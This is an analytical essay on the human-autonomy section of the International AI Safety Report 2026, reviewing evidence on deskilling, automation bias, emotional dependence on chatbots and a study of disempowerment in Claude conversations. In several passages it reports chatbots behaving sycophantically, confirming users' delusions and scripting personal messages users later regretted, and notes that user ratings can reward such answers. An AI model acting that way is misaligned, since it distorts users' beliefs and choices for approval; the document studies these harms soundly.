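# Risks to human autonomy in the International AI Safety Report 2026

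## What the report says about AI and human autonomy

Human autonomy is a person's ability to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. Philosophers and psychologists debated it long before chatbots existed, usually in connection with consent, coercion and dependence on other people. The subject now extends to general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. These include the chatbots that people consult about homework, symptoms and job applications, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. People who hand part of their thinking to such systems, or grow attached to them, may gain or lose autonomy as a result, and researchers have only begun to measure which. A section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), tries to sum up the evidence and has unusually broad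 international backing.

Governments started this series of reports at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park because they wanted a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of this second edition, with a team of more than thirty. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A panel of nominees from over 30 countries and from bodies including the EU, the OECD and the UN then reviewed a consolidated draft, as did senior researchers and reviewers from companies and civil society. The panel gave technical feedback only, and the writers kept full discretion over the text. The report draws on evidence published before December 2025 and makes no specific policy recommendations. The launch announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts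 Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), dates the release to 3 February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in India.

### How autonomy came to be one of two systemic risks

Bengio and colleagues restrict the new edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They drop bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had listed six systemic risks: labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. Of these, only labour markets kept a section in the new edition, which added one on autonomy alongside it.

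Earlier reports had already covered parts of the subject. In the first edition, Bengio mentioned excessive trust in automated advice under "passive" loss of control, a scenario in which people stop supervising AI systems because they trust them or cannot keep up with them. An October 2025 interim update in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) included two paragraphs on AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotionally engaging interaction. It connected emotional dependence on them with a wider problem of overreliance.

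Autonomy fits the report's narrowed scope a little awkwardly, because the risk does not obviously arise at the frontier. A student can lose the habit of drafting essays by relying on a chatbot of ordinary ability. Autonomy better fits the other reason for narrowing the scope, which was to concentrate on questions where scientific understanding is most limited. The narrowing was also meant to leave broader social effects to other bodies, including the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. However, the two still overlap, since the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) has a section on autonomy, flourishing and child safety.

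The report defines a systemic risk as one that results from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. Its glossary adds that such risks come from changes in behaviour, organisations or social structures "rather than directly from AI capabilities". The European Union's AI Act uses the term in nearly the opposite sense. As Bengio and colleagues quote it, the Act ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and to large-scale harm. If a hundred million people using AI each checked their facts a little less carefully, that could be a systemic risk in the report's sense, even if no single model was dangerous enough to concern regulators under the Act.

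### Authenticity, agency and competence

Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule and divide it into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means having values and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. They treat competence, which consists of understanding, planning and self-regulation, as the basis of both, because a person needs it to judge reasons before accepting them and to put decisions into effect. For this account, the section cites an earlier paper on AI and autonomy by Prunkl, one of the two lead writers. It also draws on Self-Determination Theory, from psychology, which stresses a sense of ownership over one's actions. This feeling should be distinguished from the other elements, since a person can feel fully in control while someone else is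 directing their actions.

A medical decision shows how a person can have some parts of autonomy without others. Suppose a man learns that he has an early, slow-growing prostate cancer. He can have surgery or radiotherapy, or wait under regular monitoring, and he talks the choice over with a chatbot.

His competence fails if the chatbot gives him a false figure for the risk of incontinence after surgery and he cannot spot the error. It also fails if he could have worked through the hospital's leaflet but does not because a summary was at hand. In both cases, nobody has tampered with his values, and every treatment remains open to him.

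Authenticity can fail even when he understands the figures correctly. Perhaps he has always cared most about keeping his ordinary life undisturbed, which favors monitoring. Over several evenings, the chatbot heightens a passing fear and describes monitoring as giving up, until he wants surgery for reasons he would reject if he saw how he came to hold them. Agency fails if he understands the options and knows he wants monitoring, but his insurer's software denies coverage for the scans.

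Some of these failures affect more of his autonomy than others. The refused scans leave his judgement intact, but a false figure damages both what he comes to want and how well he can pursue it, because competence supports the other two. Asking the chatbot can also increase his competence, if it explains a term and he arrives at his appointment with better questions. Bengio and colleagues accept that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy, so their standard cannot require independence from all help.

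Three further terms recur in the research. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool or another person; a shopping list is a mild example. Deskilling means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work. Automation bias means relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. Deskilling takes time, whereas automation bias can affect an expert within a minute, without any loss of skill.

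Offloading may lead to deskilling, but it need not. The report is inconsistent about whether offloading is harmful by definition. Its section on autonomy defines offloading as reducing a person's engagement and "therefore ability to act with autonomy", while the glossary mentions only reduced mental effort. The glossary's definition is better because studies still have to determine whether offloading reduces autonomy.

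### The pathways, and how sure the writers are of each

Bengio and colleagues first discuss critical thinking. People routinely delegate writing, problem-solving and searching for information to chatbots, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that they may then engage less deeply with the reasoning and, over time, maintain their skills less well. They have low confidence in this, calling the research nascent and asking for further studies. They also acknowledge that delegating tasks can free attention for other things. The wording in the executive summary is slightly firmer. There, early evidence suggests that reliance on AI "can weaken" critical thinking, whereas the section uses "may".

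The report's most confident claims are about automation bias. Research on this bias predates chatbots. Studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found that people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and that they act on its advice when it is wrong. The report cites evidence of the same tendency with AI, including in medical diagnosis, but adds that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable for the result. It attributes the bias to missed warning signs, a belief that the machine knows better, and the ordinary human preference for mental shortcuts. As another example, it describes an experiment in which a chatbot's suggestions shifted the opinions of people who were writing with its help. The same experiment appears in the report's section on manipulation, and it looks at least as much like a loss of authenticity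 as a failure to check the chatbot's suggestions.

Bengio and colleagues are confident that emotional dependence on chatbots exists, but make only modest claims about how widespread it is. They find evidence that a subset of users has developed, or is at risk of developing, a pathological dependence, which they define as including craving, submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. Part of the evidence comes from figures that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published on its own users.

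In a separate box on AI companions, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the evidence on their effects as mixed. Some studies associate heavy use with more loneliness, while others find less, and the outcome seems to depend on the user, the chatbot's design and the pattern of use. The link to autonomy rests more on argument than on measurement. The concern is that a companion could encourage compulsive use, or shape a person's beliefs and social surroundings, until independent decisions become harder. People sometimes also become attached by accident while using an ordinary chatbot for work, so the concern also applies to products that aren't sold as companions.

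AI may also affect autonomy less directly, through mental health. Delusions make people less able to hold accurate beliefs or act on their values, and some research suggests that chatbots can amplify delusional thinking in people who are already vulnerable. The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem. The influence may run partly the other way, since studies suggest that existing vulnerabilities lead people to use chatbots more. The report also notes that chatbots built for mental health support can help with symptoms in low-risk cases, although both general and specialist systems respond inconsistently when a simulated user mentions suicide.

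The last pathway is AI's effect on the information people receive. AI systems can make medicine and science easier to follow and help people discuss divisive subjects. They also introduce errors and are often sycophantic, giving answers that match the user's stated views at the expense of accuracy. The International AI Safety Report 2026 argues that poorer information distorts the beliefs and values people form and makes it harder to think well, threatening both authenticity and competence. Its sources document the errors and sycophancy, but the link from these to a loss of autonomy is an inference.

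### Decisions that institutions make about people

Bengio and colleagues open their discussion of information by naming another way AI can affect autonomy, which is by influencing what institutions decide about a person. They allude to it only once more, two sentences later, and every example that follows concerns what people read. Their list of pathways doesn't cover a cancer patient whose insurer's software turns him down, though this could happen even if he had never used a chatbot.

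Other publications discuss this aspect more fully. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024), a workbook on AI ethics, lists automated systems in social services as a threat to people's ability to make decisions about their own lives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on the judgements of 272 experts, uses a definition of lost autonomy that covers both people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. The International AI Safety Report focuses on the first and barely discusses the second.

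The report's narrower scope probably explains much of this. In the 2025 edition, Bengio covered unequal allocation of resources, hiring data and legal decisions under bias, one of the topics the new edition dropped. The omission matters to the account of autonomy because agency includes opportunity, much of which institutions control.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

No study described in the section measures autonomy as a whole. Researchers have measured whether doctors still spot tumours unaided, how people rate their own critical thinking, whether they correct a machine's mistakes, and how lonely they feel, each of which captures at most one component of autonomy. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that autonomy is hard to study because researchers have no agreed definition of it for people's dealings with AI. Outside researchers also have little access to real conversations with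 AI, and many patterns of use are so new that few studies have followed anyone for long. They call the idea that individual losses could accumulate into harm to institutions and society "highly speculative" and note that nobody yet has methods to detect such an effect.

Policymakers' first difficulty is telling temporary disruption from lasting change. If people start to perform worse without AI, they may be adjusting to a new tool or beginning a permanent decline, and the two look alike in the early months. The question is most pressing in education, because children's first habits with AI may influence which skills they develop at all. Organisations and governments also have reasons to adopt AI quickly, which leaves less time to find out whether a decline is temporary.

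Bengio and colleagues call this kind of predicament the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

The case is strong when applied to autonomy. Psychologists documented automation bias well before chatbots arrived, and it would be surprising if people were immune to it when the automated adviser writes fluent prose. Early signs of weakened skills and emotional dependence have appeared, and at least 700 million people were using the technology every week when the report was finished. A study that could settle the matter for schoolchildren would have to follow them for many years, and in the meantime they would grow up with AI under some policy. A government that waits for that study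 is therefore also choosing a policy, based on the same limited evidence as a government that acts now.

The report does not say which choice is right, and its rule against recommendations would prevent it from doing so. Its argument is also stronger for some losses than for others. Waiting does little harm if a doctor's diagnostic skill recovers after a few weeks of unaided practice, but far more if a child never acquires a skill at all.

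## Does relying on AI weaken skills and judgement?

People keep a skill by using it, so someone who hands a task to AI risks losing the ability to do it alone. A translator who only corrects AI drafts may find after a few years that she writes slowly without one. She may not notice the decline while she is using AI, because the work still gets done. Her judgement may also suffer, because checking a draft takes effort and she has little reason to check carefully when the drafts are usually right. Occasional mistakes then get through.

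The opposing view is that attention is limited, so when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to others. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to a medical journal. A doctor whose software watches for growths in the bowel might take more care to expose the whole bowel wall and to decide what to do about any growths she finds. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let staff lose the skills they need when the tool is missing or wrong. A tool might also teach, since a trainee who has watched the software pick out faint growths fifty times may start to see them herself.

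Both views could be right, since the same tool might train a novice and make an expert careless. To find out, researchers have to take the tool away and compare its users with similar people who never had it, which few studies have done.

### Finding growths without the software

The main evidence that Bengio and colleagues offer for lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the video screen. The centres then used it on some dates and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen endoscopists, who had each performed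 more than 2,000 colonoscopies, carried out these 1,443 examinations.

Before the software arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. Bengio and colleagues write that the ability to detect tumours dropped "by 6%", but the drop was 6 percentage points. A 6% fall would have left the rate at 26.7%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, puts the loss at about 21% of the starting rate. The estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, or from about a twentieth of the starting rate to more than a third.

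The doctors do not seem to have missed more of the most dangerous growths. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a summary for gastroenterologists, reports that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. The doctors found cancer in six patients before the software arrived and in eight afterwards. These numbers don't suggest a change, but they are too small to rule one out.

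A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused the decline, because other things may have changed over the same winter. Zhou points out that the paper leaves unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. It also doesn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. However, the known differences between the earlier and later patients do not explain the fall. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and this should have raised the detection rate. After adjusting for sex, age and other factors, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower, a slightly bigger drop than the raw figures imply.

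Even if the Polish software was responsible, the result is limited evidence about general-purpose AI. The software only draws a doctor's attention to spots on a video, and doctors can't ask it questions. The skill in question is watching the video closely. People who use a chatbot decide when to consult it and can ask for an explanation instead of an answer, which might protect their skills. But they can also hand over far more of their thinking than an endoscopist can.

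Other studies of colonoscopy have not found the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years after it installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms. The study analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, matching patients examined with and without AI. In the rooms without software, endoscopists who already found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients kept improving, and the others neither improved nor declined. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the software.

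Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, interpret the same data less favourably. Doctors working without the software found more of the dangerous lesions, especially invasive cancers, and Henry and East suspect that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reports 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it. The team attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients, because the cancers averaged two centimetres across and doctors would hardly need software to see them. This is plausible, but if such differences remained after matching, they also weaken the team's own finding that skills held up.

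A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 comes closer to a proper test. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for which doctor performed each examination, that final rate hardly differed from the starting rate. The researchers therefore found no loss of skill and no clear learning. However, three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase,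 so the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction.

Pedersen and colleagues offer an explanation for the conflict with the Polish result. When Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish decline may therefore have been a temporary habit of waiting for the software. Levartovsky and Kopylov describe such a habit in another letter about the Polish study, citing eye-tracking research in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on. They infer that doctors start looking for its markings instead of for polyps. If that is what happened, "deskilling" is the wrong word, but the habit would still be a problem for a hospital that switches between working with and without the software.

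Trainees are a separate case because they may have no earlier skill to return to. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials and finds that these doctors detect more adenomas when they use AI. It identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for research. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with detection software did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists.

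### Surveys and brain recordings

Critical thinking is harder to measure than colonoscopy outcomes, and the best-known studies of AI's effect on it are weaker. *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), a survey of 666 people cited by Bengio and colleagues, found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a scale of critical thinking. A greater tendency to offload mental work statistically accounted for at least part of the link.

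The respondents rated their own thinking, though, and a modest person may give herself a lower score than a careless one. It is also unclear whether using AI weakens critical thinking, or whether weak critical thinkers use AI more because they dislike effortful thinking. Gerlich's statistical model treats offloading as the step between AI use and poorer thinking, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish that order.

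In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 volunteers to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, and recorded electrical activity from their scalps as they wrote. Those using ChatGPT showed the least neural engagement. This is to be expected when people offload work to a tool, and it is not evidence that anyone became worse at writing.

Another session came closer to testing that. Some of the ChatGPT users now wrote without it, and their brains still showed weaker connectivity than those of people who had practised unaided. But only 18 volunteers took part, and some of them were switching the other way, from writing unaided to using ChatGPT. The people who had practised unaided were also more used to the task. The phrase "accumulation of cognitive debt" in the paper's subtitle is a strong description of a difference between such small groups.

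### Testing learners after the AI is gone

Randomised trials of learning give clearer results. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports one with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Others used a tutoring version that offered hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers, and a third group had only their usual materials. During practice, students with the ordinary version scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had never had it.

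This is good evidence that easy access to answers can hold back learning, and that a tool's design matters. It is weaker evidence that a well-designed tool will teach. The tutor more than doubled students' scores in practice and avoided the harm to learning, but it left them no better at mathematics than classmates who used ordinary materials.

Adults learning a professional skill showed a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. About half could use an AI assistant, which did not make them significantly faster on average. In a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the group that had the assistant averaged 50%, and the group that did not averaged 67%. Participants who asked the assistant conceptual questions tended to do much better on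 the quiz than those who had it write the code. This does not prove that asking questions protected their learning, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and keener learners may have asked more questions.

Both trials tested people soon after they had used the AI, so the results cannot show whether the learners later caught up. Both also involved skills that people were still learning. For adults who already have a skill, the best evidence is still the colonoscopy studies, which conflict. No comparable trial has followed experienced writers or analysts through months of chatbot use.

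### Accepting wrong suggestions

Bengio and colleagues cite *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a large experiment on automation bias. The researchers gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Beside each table was a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, "according to the AI", and the workers had to judge whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves to control the errors. They randomly varied whether workers had to correct the figures they rejected, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of workers would earn a bonus.

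Bengio and colleagues correctly report that people were less likely to correct the AI when this took extra effort, but overall accuracy did not suffer. Workers who had to supply a correction judged 68% of the suggestions correctly, against 66% for the rest. They missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, a far higher share than most people would tolerate in a tool they used every day. With a more reliable tool, reluctance to correct it would raise accuracy further, although a single missed error could still do serious harm in a hospital.

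Bengio and colleagues also cite the finding that people with favourable attitudes to AI corrected it less. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes in a survey a week earlier and could not assign them at random, so some other trait might explain the difference. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 workers (44%) had taken the survey.

The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. Some mistakes probably happened because workers didn't know the accounting rules. Workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers but only 31% of errors that required them to understand those rules. In one table, where the suggested figure was correct but confirming it took specialist knowledge, only 21% of workers judged it correctly. Workers who make mistakes for this reason need training in emissions accounting, and a warning about trusting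 machines would do little to help them.

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write, citing other research, that early interactions with a system "strongly shape later behaviour". Beck and colleagues tested this directly and found that it made no meaningful difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect. Participants spent only a few minutes on an unfamiliar task, which may be too short to form a habit, but the report should still have qualified its claim more.

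### Remedies for over-reliance

Making people think before they accept a suggestion has the most direct experimental support of the remedies that Bengio and colleagues list. Buçinca and colleagues tested interfaces designed to do this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), for example by asking users to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer. People followed wrong advice less often than when the AI only explained its answers. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company competing for users has little reason to adopt them.

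Another suggestion, from research on older forms of automation, is to hold people accountable. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment made no clear difference to accuracy, but a chance of winning 75 pence is a weak test of how people behave when they have to answer to a patient or a manager.

Organisations could also run "reliance drills", exercises that test whether staff notice when an AI system is wrong. The paper Bengio and colleagues cite for these drills proposes the method but does not show that it improves judgement. Drills would at least measure the problem, and Beck and colleagues' results suggest that they should include errors of understanding as well as obvious slips. For doctors, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. If the Polish decline was a temporary habit, such practice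 might be enough to reverse it, but no trial has tested this yet.

The evidence that AI literacy, the ability to use AI tools well, helps is weaker. Bengio and colleagues suggest that teaching it could let students benefit from automation without sacrificing their intellectual development, but they cite Gerlich's survey, which did not test any teaching. In a study they cite on automation bias in medicine, Qazi and colleagues (2025) observed the bias in physicians who had already had AI training, so the training may have reduced the bias but evidently did not remove it.

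Bengio and colleagues also raise an objection to most of these measures. People often delegate to AI because it is convenient, and making them do the work themselves removes some of that benefit. The objection is strong for an office worker who needs a routine letter and doesn't want to get better at writing them, but weak for the Turkish students, whose exercises were only for practice. Doctors fall in between. Their patients benefit if the software finds more adenomas, and Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which it raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such trials exaggerate the gain, because the doctors in the comparison groups may already have been relying on the software elsewhere. A hospital therefore can't tell how much unaided practice is worth until it measures how its doctors perform with and without the software.

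## When does dependence on AI become a loss of autonomy?

The trials of doctors, students and programmers measured what people could do once they no longer had the AI. A poor result may mean that someone has come to depend on the tool, but it does not mean that they have less control over their own life. People also depend on calculators, accountants and spouses without obviously giving up their autonomy.

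Personal messages are a useful test case, since people usually care what is in them. Suppose Leila finds her sister difficult, and for a year has had a chatbot write her replies. She pastes in each message and usually sends the draft unchanged. The sisters get on better now, but when the chatbot is down, Leila stares at the screen and puts off replying.

### Skills, outcomes and relationships

Bengio and colleagues treat competence as the basis of autonomy, so on their account Leila has lost some autonomy because she plans and judges less well in a part of her life that matters to her, even if every message so far has turned out fine. Her weaker skills also mean that if a software update made the drafts colder, she might be slow to notice and would struggle to fix them. But it is hard to decide which skills count on this account, because almost every useful tool weakens some skill in its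 users, and most of these losses don't seem to matter.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, judge dependence by its outcomes instead. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. (This differs from gradual disempowerment, a hypothesis about humanity's influence over society as a whole.) Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to form accurate beliefs, make authentic value judgements or act on their values. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill but no power. Two of the paper's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also belonged to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report, so the two views don't come from rival groups.

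By this test, Leila may have lost nothing if the messages say what she means. By contrast, Sharma and colleagues describe someone who values a forest but is short of time, so he asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates his position, the exchange has disempowered him, even though he could have written a better one himself.

The comparison with GPS slightly understates the risk of relying on chatbots. A driver using GPS has already chosen a destination, but someone who asks a chatbot what to say to her sister is also getting help deciding what she wants. Leila might find out whether she is still angry by writing the reply herself. If so, she needs the skill of writing such replies to know her own mind, and even Sharma and colleagues would count losing it as a loss of autonomy.

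Relational theories of autonomy start from an objection that feminist philosophers, among them Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, raised to the ideal of an autonomous person who needs nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes Jennifer Nedelsky's view that what enables people to be autonomous is "not isolation, but relationships", such as those with parents, teachers and friends. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, mentions Joel Anderson's idea that autonomy needs "scaffolding", which includes technology and the built environment as well as other people. The chatbot could be part of Leila's scaffolding. Perhaps she used to leave her sister's messages unanswered for weeks, and the drafts let her keep up a relationship she values.

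Relational theorists do not approve of every kind of dependence, however. They have debated Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and seldom forms interests of her own. She does all this willingly. Harry Frankfurt holds that a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it, and by that standard she seems autonomous. Susan Babbitt disagrees, because habitual servility has come to define the wife's sense of self. Andrea Westlund argues that a woman can freely commit herself to norms that subordinate her, as long as she is answerable to others for that commitment.

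Westlund's condition works well for messages. Suppose the sister phones and asks what Leila meant by needing "some space". On this view, the message is Leila's if she can explain and defend the phrase, even if she couldn't have written it herself. If she has to ask the chatbot what it meant, the message probably isn't hers.

### What Claude's users hand over

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, applied their definition to 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from none to severe.

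A transcript seldom reveals what a person values, so the ratings mostly concern the potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls both the patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. That creates potential for disempowerment even if the doctor behaves perfectly. They looked for three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential, where a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance because Claude confirms a delusion.
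- Value judgement distortion potential, where the user hands moral judgements to Claude, for instance by asking whether a partner is "toxic" and accepting the verdict.
- Action distortion potential, where the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, as Leila does.

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message, and found none for value judgements. To show what such rates could mean at scale, they applied them to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. The table extends their calculation to cases of actual distortion.

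| Finding | Share of conversations | Conversations per day, out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs of actual distortion of beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs of actual distortion of actions | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | about 0.3% | about 300,000 |

The daily figures assume that other chatbots resemble Claude, which is doubtful. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those showed moderate or severe potential of any kind. The share was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% in those about health or society. A chatbot that people use mainly for personal matters could therefore have a much higher overall rate.

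Other users share Leila's habit. Complete scripts were the most common form of action distortion potential, and personal relationships were the most common subject. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted, then came back and said they regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

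The 8% is closer to a measure of dependence than to the share of people who lost autonomy. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes, but they rate action distortion potential higher the more a user delegates. Leila could be rated severe if she ran her job and finances the same way, even if every message expressed exactly what she meant. The rating therefore can't settle whether dependence is a loss of autonomy, which is the point in dispute.

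The figures for actual distortion could be too high or too low. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study has no comparison group to show how many regrets Claude caused. The researchers think their estimates are probably too low, because they did not follow users between conversations and could count a regret only if the user expressed it in the same one. But actual distortion is so rare that even a few false alarms per thousand conversations would far outnumber the real cases. The check against human raters does not rule that out. The model's rating was within one level of the human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate".

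The same team studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds more often than average. Approval was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs. This is probably because people who regret a message know that something went wrong, while people with a false belief usually don't. Companies that train models on such ratings could end up rewarding the distortion. Sharma and colleagues tested, on 360 invented prompts, one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, and found that it neither discouraged nor noticeably favoured disempowering answers.

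Disempowerment potential became more common in these rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The sharp rise came shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers do not claim that the new models caused it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models also give people fewer simple failures to complain about, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of rated conversations. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the increase, since the rate also rose within those topics.

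### Companions and emotional dependence

A person can also depend on a chatbot for company without delegating anything to it. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI looked for signs such as "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships", so the estimate does not include everyone who enjoys talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that its system produces some false positives and that the estimate may change substantially as its methods improve.

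Such attachment would trouble a relational theorist, because it crowds out the friends and family who help a person stay autonomous. A user who keeps meaning to stop and can't also lacks some competence, which includes self-regulation. To test whether chatbots cause this attachment, researchers have to assign people to use them, and the results of two such trials seem to conflict.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Those who used it longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. A bad month, for example, could lead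 someone both to talk to a chatbot more and to end up lonelier. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the study also cannot show how participants would have fared without it.

Fang and colleagues randomised what people talked about with a chatbot. Participants given a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, became lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among people who talked for longer, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. Intimate conversation may therefore not be the main cause of attachment, though all these differences were small.

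In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular AI companion, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

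These results are compatible. Guingrich and Graziano compared modest use with none and found no harm on average, although with fewer than 80 people in each group they could have missed a small effect. Fang and colleagues found that heavier users fared worse, perhaps because lonely people talk more or because harm begins only with heavy use. Their participants averaged just over five minutes a day, so the study provides little evidence about someone who spends every evening with a companion. Two other randomised trials, which Sharma and colleagues mention, also found no clear long-term benefit to users' well-being. None of these findings settles whether users lose autonomy, since a lonely person may still make her own decisions.

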